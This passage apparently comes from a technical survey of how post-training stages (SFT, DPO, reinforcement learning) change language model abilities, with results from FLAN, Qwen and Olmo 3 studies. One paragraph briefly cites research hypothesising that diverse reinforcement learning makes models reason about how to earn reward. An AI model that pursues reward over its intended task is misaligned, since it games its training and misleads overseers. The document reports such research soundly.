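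To explain the drops in loss, He and colleagues used a separate small model to turn each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close each training item was to the test items. The loss fell sharply when training reached items very similar to the test set. They report that putting such items first greatly improves generalisation, and that similarity between individual items predicts generalisation better than task boundaries do.

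Holding out whole clusters of tasks doesn't guarantee that the test tasks are unlike the training tasks. A reading question about whether a passage supports a statement is close to an entailment problem, even if researchers put the two in different clusters. Google also removed similar tasks when it trained FLAN, but this can't catch every resemblance.

The finding doesn't distinguish access from skill, though, because similar items often share a form as well as a subject. Suppose that the right answer to a test question is "yes" and that a model gives this word a probability of 10%, with the rest spread over sentences, other questions and "no". Its loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. It then trains on other yes/no questions and learns to put half its probability on each word. Its loss falls by 70%, to $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, even though it still can't tell which answer is right.

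### Flipped and meaningless labels

Another approach is to change the labels on the worked examples in a prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023), Google researchers did this with seven classification tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. In one setting they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, so the model could do the task only by learning from the examples what each word stood for. In the other they flipped the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples should score below chance.

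Among the models tested, larger ones performed better with unrelated labels and were more likely to follow flipped ones. As the share of flipped labels rose, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 90% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy barely changed because they kept using the labels in their ordinary sense when classifying reviews.

Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM shows how instruction tuning affects each ability. With unrelated labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat untuned PaLM of the same size by 9.6% and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy, scored against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Tuning made the models better at learning what a meaningless label stands for, but worse at accepting that a familiar label has changed its meaning. Wei and Zhou conclude that tuning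 strengthened the models' reliance on familiar meanings more than their ability to learn new ones.

Neither simple view explains this well. The flipped prompts require answers in the same form as the ordinary ones, so a lesson about form alone can't explain why Flan-PaLM resisted them. A likelier reason is that the label "positive" meant positive in nearly all of the tuning data, so relying on the ordinary meaning almost always worked. If so, the models learned a habit of relying on that meaning, which helps on most tests but hurts on unusual ones.

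Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, found a similar habit when the conflict came from the instruction itself. They told tuned Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option, to name the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to a sum. Their failure rate counts only questions that a model gets right when asked normally, and is the share of these on which it still gives the ordinary right answer:

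$$\text{failure rate} = P\big(\hat y_{\text{unusual}} = y \;\big|\; \hat y_{\text{normal}} = y\big)$$

where $y$ is the ordinary right answer and $\hat y$ is the model's answer under each instruction. The table shows averages over three wordings for four of their nine datasets.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle (reading) | ARC-Challenge (science) | Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | MultiArith (sums) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
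| 0.8B | 96% | 80% | 94% | 61% |
| 2B | 98% | 92% | 84% | 22% |
| 4B | 81% | 36% | 37% | 20% |
| 9B | 25% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 27B | 4% | 1% | 9% | 18% |

The 2-billion-parameter model answered 81% of the reading questions correctly whether it was told to answer correctly or incorrectly. When told to answer incorrectly, the largest model did so on nearly all the reading and science questions, but it still gave its usual answer to about one in six arithmetic problems.

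Wording made a large difference at middle sizes. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have followed some wordings almost always and others hardly ever.

Some of these failures may reflect a lack of ability rather than a habit. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so a small model had to find the right option and avoid it in a single step. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only tuned models, so they can't tell whether tuning caused the habit. Wei and Zhou's comparison with untuned PaLM suggests that tuning can strengthen a habit.

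Their results also show a weakness in ordinary zero-shot tests. The instructions in these tests match what a model would do with the question anyway, so a small tuned model can score well while almost ignoring them. Higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that a model follows instructions better.

### Post-training without pretraining

If post-training only brought out abilities a model learned in pretraining, it should not help a model with random weights. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested this in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, using four Qwen2.5 architectures with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one set of randomly initialized models on 3.2 million mathematics problems and another on 2.6 million programming problems, all with worked solutions, and gave the pretrained versions the same training. The datasets' creators had already removed problems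 that closely resembled the test questions.

The next table gives the average accuracy of single attempts. "Strict" scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while "relaxed" scoring uses looser rules to find the answer. The brief pretraining used 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the amount normally used to pretrain Qwen2.5.

| Model | MATH-500, 7B | Competition mathematics, 7B | Programming (LiveCodeBench v5), 14B |
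|---|---|---|---|
| Base, strict scoring | 4.2 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Base, relaxed scoring | 61.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| No pretraining, then tuned | 79.5 | 27.1 | 51.0 |
| Brief pretraining, then tuned | 88.0 | 39.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pretraining, then tuned | 93.6 | 47.9 | 60.3 |

Hassid and colleagues put the gap between models with and without pretraining at 8 to 20 points. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model without pretraining scores over 40% lower, in relative terms, than the pretrained one. Still, a network that had never seen ordinary text solved over a quarter of these problems, which an account based purely on access cannot explain.

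The base model's rows show how much a strict answer format can distort a comparison. On MATH-500, tuning the 7-billion-parameter model seems to add 89 points, from 4.2 to 93.6. Relaxed scoring accounts for 58 of them, because the base model had often found the answer but not presented it properly. The remaining 32 points could be skill. Relaxed scoring also reduces the advantage of the model without pretraining over the base model from 75 points to 18, or to 5 if each model gets five attempts.

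Format matters far less on the harder tests. On competition mathematics, relaxed scoring raises the base model's score only to 4.8, and tuning then raises it to 47.9. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-shot prompt may not have shown the base model's full ability, but learned skill could still account for much of the 43-point gap.

The amount of training explains much of the contrast with the earlier experiments. Each model processed about 100 billion tokens, roughly 400 times as many as in FLAN's tuning and more than half as many as Wang and colleagues used to pretrain their models. At that scale, pretraining and post-training differ largely in name. Other language models often write the worked solutions in such datasets, so a network without pretraining can still benefit indirectly from another model's pretraining.

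The skill was also narrow, since models trained from scratch on either mathematics or programming did poorly at the other. More surprisingly, fully pretrained models failed similarly after training on only one of the two. This experiment is strong evidence that post-training can teach skill, but the training did not produce the transfer to new types of task that FLAN and T0 aimed for.

Hassid and colleagues chose mathematics and programming, which suit their case because they need little knowledge of the world. They also used no reinforcement learning. They point out that reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, because a model that never produces a correct solution receives no reward to learn from.

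### Reinforcement learning seen from inside the network

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves a model's performance in other subjects, while supervised tuning on the same material tends to reduce it. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. They trained two Qwen base models on a set of mathematics problems, once with supervised examples of reasoning and once with rewards for correct final answers.

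| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 | 23.6 |
| + supervised tuning | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 28.4 |
| + supervised tuning | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 26.4 |
| + reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 32.8 |

The largest gain outside mathematics is on CommonsenseQA, where the smaller base model scored 20.1%, about the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The larger base model already scored 77.6% and gained nothing. Tuning therefore seems more likely to have taught the smaller model to handle the test's format than to have improved its common sense.

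Shi and colleagues compared the networks using a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of several models with one shared set of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that may correspond to something recognisable, such as a type of word or a step in reasoning. Supervised tuning created many new features and dropped some of the base model's. Reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's features and changed them gradually. This fits the scores, since a model that loses fewer features should also forget less.

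They then looked for features that carry the benefit to other subjects. They took only the questions from five question-answering tests that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. For each test, they picked out features that were more active in the reinforcement-trained model on these questions, then kept those that appeared in all five tests. That left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

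Switching these features off in the trained models lowered scores by 14 to 46 points on the selected questions. Forcing them to a high value in the base models raised scores by 12.5 to 56 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already contained the necessary knowledge and lacked only the signal to use it.

The way Shi and colleagues chose the questions may exaggerate these effects. They selected questions that the base model always got wrong and the trained model always got right, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score from zero and lower the trained model's from 100%. If forcing the features made a base model answer at random, it would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. Several of the reported gains are no larger than that, though others clearly are. Disturbing an equal number of random features and scoring all the questions would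 give a fairer estimate. Shi and colleagues do report effects in the same direction on two tests that they didn't use to choose the features.

Their models trained only on mathematics, so task variety can't explain why the benefit spread. Variety may still affect which strategies a model learns. *Physics of RL*, a post based on a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward, instead of learning behaviours that score well without such reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

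In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly near the network's output. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic signs, the markers around formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that grew weaker respond to the things and units in the problem.

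They gave each answer a strict score, which required it to appear inside the prescribed tags, and a lenient score, which did not. Reinforcement learning greatly raised the strict score, while the lenient score changed much less. They then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity without any training.

| | Starting model | With features added | After reinforcement learning |
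|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the prescribed tags | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Uses the tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Adding random directions instead did not produce the same peak. Shi and colleagues' experiment needs this kind of control because its questions were selected. Short reinforcement learning therefore mostly made this model's answers easier for the scoring program to find.

Du and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems it could not solve before. They found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most probable next token, and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model. It got 23.5% of these answers right and solved every problem at least once. The model could already produce correct solutions, and reinforcement learning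 made them more likely. The test used only 29 school-level problems and a model specialised in mathematics, so it does not show what happens on problems that the original model almost never solves.

Training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain. About 86% of the strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved gradually. A study that stops early will therefore measure mostly better access to existing skills, even if longer training would also teach some new skill.

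## Olmo: one model family followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Most developers publish only a finished model, or at best a base model and a tuned one, and any difference between those two could have come from any stage in between. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI also publishes the versions of its Olmo models that it saved during training, together with the training data and code. Outsiders can therefore test the same model after each stage of training (pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR). Anthropic had compared versions saved across a thousand steps of RLHF, but only its own staff could run that comparison.

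### The Olmo 3 pipeline

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of them from web pages. A second stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, programming and question answering. A shorter third stage prepares the model for long documents and produces the base model.

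The team made three kinds of tuned model from it:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on 200,000 pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages with different data, and its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model.
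- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO, and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

The team calls its reinforcement learning RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), although programs check only mathematics, code, and whether a response obeys stated constraints. Another language model grades ordinary chat.

For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

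$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The right answers then have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

### Scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

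PopQA consists of short factual questions, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for school students, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. IFEval and IFBench test whether a response meets constraints. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges whether a response is better than a reference response, with a correction for length. The last column for each model shows its score after reinforcement learning (RL).

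| Test | Parameters | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RL | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| | 32B | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| | 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| MATH | 7B | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
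| | 32B | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7B | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| | 32B | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7B | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| | 32B | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| | 32B | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 7B | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
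| | 32B | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| | 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

All these tests are zero-shot in that the prompts contain no worked examples, but most do not test held-out tasks. For MATH, the team generated 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 in the benchmark's training set, and used them in midtraining. Some constraints in the reinforcement learning prompts came from IFEval itself. IFBench is a better test of transfer because its constraints were new to the model, although training had included others of the same kind. The team searched the midtraining and post-training data for the test questions and removed the matches it found.

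No stage after SFT changes MMLU scores by more than 3 points. Think already scores about 95% on MATH after SFT and barely changes after that, while Instruct's MATH score rises at both later stages. AIME scores rise at every stage in all four models. DPO improves Think's programming but lowers its scores for following constraints by 2 to 3 points, and reinforcement learning then raises those scores by 8 to 13. AlpacaEval shows the opposite pattern, with large gains from DPO and losses from reinforcement learning in three of the four models.

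Some of the smaller changes could be noise. When the team repeated the tests, scores typically varied by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, but by only 0.2 on MMLU.

The team later extended reinforcement learning for the larger Think model from 750 steps to 2,300. IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1, while AlpacaEval fell by another 5 points, to its level after SFT. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of compute. The stopping point therefore affects both the size of the gains and which abilities decline.

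### How factual accuracy moves

In all four models, DPO raises the PopQA score by 4 to 5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowers it by 1 to 7. Scores on this test vary by less than 0.2 points between runs, so noise can't explain the pattern. The larger Think model and the smaller Instruct model end up below their SFT checkpoints.

DPO probably did not teach the models many new facts. PopQA marks a response correct if it contains the reference answer, so a response that mentions more names is more likely to be marked correct. Preference training tends to lengthen responses, which might account for some of the rise.

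The previous generation, OLMo 2, recalled more facts. Its tuned 32-billion-parameter model scores 37.2 on PopQA, 12 points more than the larger Olmo 3 Instruct model. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight loss of general knowledge in the Olmo 3 base models to their emphasis on science and mathematics. But on Natural Questions, another test of factual recall, the two generations' 32-billion-parameter base models are only 2.4 points apart (51.4 and 49.0). Some of the PopQA gap may therefore come from post-training, though the two tests differ.

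A randomised experiment suggests that post-training erases little of what a model has learned. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied whether one can detect that a document was in a model's training data. They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, inserting one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Among documents that the model had not seen before, a single exposure raised the log-probability of each token by 0.0221 on average compared with the document left out, which makes a token about 2% more likely.

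After they put this model and the official version through all of OLMo 2's post-training, 89% of the effect remained. The rest of midtraining had weakened the effect far more. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of that stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. However, the experiment measured the probability of a document's wording, and a model can retain a trace of the wording yet get worse at answering questions about the content.

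SFT can also make a model less accurate by teaching it to answer questions when it doesn't know the facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 example answers from a public SFT dataset into separate claims. For each claim that depended on knowledge, they asked the base model five questions to test whether it could consistently recall the fact. Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B failed the test on about a fifth of these claims. They then had another model rewrite the answers without the failed claims, and tuned the base model on the rewritten answers.

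| Biographies by Qwen 3 4B | Ordinary SFT | SFT without unknown claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that the evidence supports | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals, out of 500 requests | 4 | 252 |

A smaller share of the second model's claims was false, mostly because it declined to write about people it knew little about. It also gave only half as many supported facts. Becker and colleagues report that this kind of SFT can reduce false claims in Olmo 3 7B too. The effect of SFT on factuality therefore depends partly on whether the measure rewards attempts or penalises errors.

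### Same responses, different training method

The scores by stage can't show why DPO helps, because the DPO stage changed both the data and the training method. Ettinger and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Think model. For each prompt, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. They trained one copy of the model with DPO on the pairs, and gave another copy more SFT on the preferred responses alone.

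| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| + SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| + DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the Olmo model's score on all ten tests, even though Qwen3 32B scores higher than Olmo on every one. The team conjectures that these responses were weaker than the examples Olmo had already learned from.

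DPO's loss function suggests why the same responses could still be useful:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model. SFT trains the model to reproduce everything in the preferred response, including its faults. DPO depends only on how much the preferred response gains in probability over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ relative to the rejected one, so the effects of a fault that both share should largely cancel.

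If that is right, a wide difference in quality within each pair should matter more than a good preferred response. The team's experiments with Instruct support this. When the team updated its older method of collecting pairs by using stronger models, the average score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from OLMo 2's data. Adding responses from weak models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4.

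### Reinforcement learning from two starting points

The team also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Training | Average of ten tests | MMLU | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 74.9 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.8 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 77.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
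| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 77.9 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The run from the DPO checkpoint finished 2.2 points higher on average than the run from the SFT checkpoint, although reinforcement learning added less to it (1.4 points, compared with 1.8). On these averages, DPO raised the model's starting score and most of that lead remained, but DPO did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. About a third of the final gap comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in the suite, and the scores come from a single evaluation run. On IFEval, where DPO had lowered the score, the two runs finished at about the same level, so reinforcement learning made up the loss.

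DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. The team takes this as a sign that DPO extends what the model can do, not just its reliability. As with Anthropic's code models, though, the gain may only mean that rare solutions became more common.

The mixture of tasks also matters. When the team used reinforcement learning only to teach the model to obey constraints, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. When the mixture also included mathematics, code and chat, the IFEval score reached a similar level and the AlpacaEval score stayed high.

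### Recall from the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured a narrower ability across checkpoints, the recall of information in the prompt rather than facts from pretraining. Their prompts list arbitrary pairs of words, add some distracting text, and end with an unfinished sentence that should be completed with the partner of one of the words. The model is right if it gives the correct word the highest probability among the candidates.

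| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| SFT | 58 |
| DPO | 49 |
| RLVR | 48 |

Nearly all the improvement appears at SFT, which seems to have made the model better at using its prompt, an ability that many zero-shot tests need. The improvement can't come from new knowledge, because the prompt contains the answer, or from more readable answers, because the model doesn't have to write one. The accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) at identifying the right word also rose from 79% to 95% at this stage.

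Later training can weaken the same ability. In the version of Olmo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning on code directly from the base model, accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. That is 24 fewer right answers in 300 trials, about twice the standard error if the trials are independent. A drop of this size in one run is only modest evidence, but it contrasts with the Qwen models in which reinforcement learning on mathematics strengthened features that also helped in other subjects.

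### Where the variety of answers goes

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can do well on tests that allow one attempt, but it gains little from further attempts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this in 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and used a separate network to turn each output into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of vectors:

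$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Here $K$ is 16, and $D$ is zero if all the outputs mean the same thing. The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

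Think and Instruct end up with similar diversity but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the early collapse in Think to its SFT data, in which just two models wrote the reasoning. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources. Its SFT started from Think's collapsed checkpoint and restored some of the lost diversity, so the −38 in the table is the net result of both rounds of SFT. When the researchers stopped Think from reasoning before it answered, accuracy fell on hard tasks but diversity did not recover, so the loss is in the weights and not just an effect of the response format.

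Losing variety can be harmless, because wrong answers add to variety too. When the researchers count only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remains on IFEval, compared with 38% on MBPP, a programming test. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the base model is right 56% of the time on a single attempt and Think is right 93% of the time, but both solve at least 94% of the problems within 16 attempts. So for easy mathematics, post-training mainly made the model reliable at solving problems it could already solve.

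RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce diversity much. But RL-Zero's training also changed the model less. A judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time.

### The checkpoint that tuning starts from

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after tuning. The published Olmo 3 scores can't be used to test this, because the team tuned its released models from the end of base training. Others could test it by applying the same tuning to earlier checkpoints.

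What Olmo 3 does show is how much the last part of base training matters. The table gives averages over groups of tests.

| Parameters | After | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
| | Midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
| | Long documents | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.9 |
| 32B | Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| | Midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
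| | Long documents | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Midtraining uses less than 2% as much text as pretraining, but it more than doubled the smaller model's mathematics score. The published base model already includes this gain, so later training seems to achieve less when "base model" means that model rather than the checkpoint after pretraining.

Midtraining also includes much of the material used in instruction tuning. About 5 billion of its tokens come from the Flan data and 1.1 billion from a newer SFT dataset. Together they are about 25 times as much text as Google used to tune FLAN in 2021. About 8 billion more tokens are worked reasoning, mostly written by other models.

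Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7. Mathematics improved most, from 43.1 to 48.7, and all the other groups of tests improved by 1 to 3 points. The experiment added both kinds of data at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the instructions.

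A base model trained this way has already seen many requests followed by answers, so it is more likely to answer a plain request. It therefore has less to learn from SFT, which narrows the gap between the base model and its tuned version.

Better base scores don't always lead to better tuned ones. Between two rounds of work on the midtraining mixture, the base average rose by 1.0 point, while the average after a short SFT run rose by only 0.1. By the final round, the base average had risen by a further 2.4 points and the tuned average by a further 2.0.

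The format of the instructions can matter more than their content. In one trial, the midtraining data included the special markers that chat software places around each turn. The model wrote these markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When ordinary text replaced the markers in the same layout, the score was 46.0. The team left the markers out until SFT.

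The starting checkpoint also affects later stages. Starting Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint raised its average on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8 and barely changed the length of its answers. When the team applied reinforcement learning without SFT to two early base models, the one with too little reasoning in its midtraining data did not learn to write longer solutions. Random rewards brought no improvement on any test, which suggests that the gains from real rewards did not come from memorised test questions.

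### What explains the uneven gains

Comparisons between successive released checkpoints are observational, because several things can change at once. Between SFT and DPO, for example, the training method, the prompts and the source of the responses all change. This limitation applies to the scores by stage, the fall in PopQA, the recall failures in OLMo 2, and the contrast in diversity between Think and Instruct, which differ in both their data and their starting points. Banaei and colleagues assigned their documents at random, so their result supports a causal claim most strongly. The Olmo team's experiments are the next strongest evidence, since most changed only one part of the training, but many rely on a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

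These experiments best support the view that a training stage improves the abilities its data and rewards target, and sometimes weakens others. Training on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and a broader mixture prevented that drop. The fall in PopQA scores during reinforcement learning also fits this view, because little in the rewards depended on recalling obscure facts, but no experiment has tested whether that explains the fall.

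SFT and DPO gave different results on the same preferred responses, so gains depend on the method as well as the data. They also depend on how much room a model has left to improve. After SFT, Think could gain almost nothing on MATH, while Instruct, which started 20 to 30 points lower, gained about 20.

Model size explains less here than in the early experiments at Google and Anthropic. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, both sizes of Instruct gained about 2 points on MMLU and about 20 on MATH. On AIME 2025, the larger model gained 50 points and the smaller one 25. However, the team let the larger model write up to 16,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning and the smaller one only 8,000, so size may not be the reason. These results don't show how much SFT itself adds at each size, because the team tested its base models with a different set of tests.

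## Base and tuned models of several families on the same tests

The Olmo experiments follow one model family. Researchers who gave the same tests to models from several developers have reached opposite results. In 2022, two of the three most accurate models, out of 30, were tuned. In January 2026, base models beat their tuned versions on school mathematics by up to 33 points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers wrote the prompts, how many attempts they allowed and how they read the answers.

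### Two comparisons with worked examples

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under one protocol. OpenAI's tuned text-davinci-002 was the most accurate on the 16 core tests. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model also ranked in the top three, close to an untuned model from Microsoft and Nvidia with ten times as many parameters. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction tuning has broad advantages, and that human feedback may be a more efficient way to improve accuracy than increasing model size.

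Their prompts contained five worked examples, so these were not zero-shot results. The tuned models also did not always score higher. OpenAI's model index for researchers lists code-davinci-002 as the base model of text-davinci-002, and Liang and colleagues tested both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model scored 52.1% and the tuned one 35.0%. On RAFT, a collection of 11 varied classification tasks, the original GPT-3 scored 67.5%, text-davinci-002 66.7% and Anthropic's model 50.8%. On factual questions without a passage to consult, Anthropic's model scored 28.7% and the larger untuned model 38.5%.

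Liang and colleagues describe the OpenAI and Anthropic models as the only instruction-tuned ones in the comparison, but their list also includes T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of T0. It came second on the BBQ bias questions but did little better than guessing on film reviews. The five examples in the test prompts may have hurt it, because T0's tuning prompts had none, and a T5 model that Longpre and colleagues tuned on BigScience's prompts did worse on MMLU with examples than without.

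The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, so these few-shot results don't rule out a zero-shot gain. Anthropic's large models kept about the same few-shot scores after RLHF, while their zero-shot scores rose.

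Post-training made GPT-4's calibration clearly worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the answers to which it gives a 60% probability are right. Calibration can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 60% on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. If training raises that probability to 95% without changing which option comes top, the model still gets 60 right, but its confidence is 35 percentage points too high.

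### School mathematics with twenty attempts

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions, ranging in size from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to Moonshot's Kimi K2 with a trillion. They measured pass@20, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 20 attempts. The table gives the results for GSM8K.

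| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
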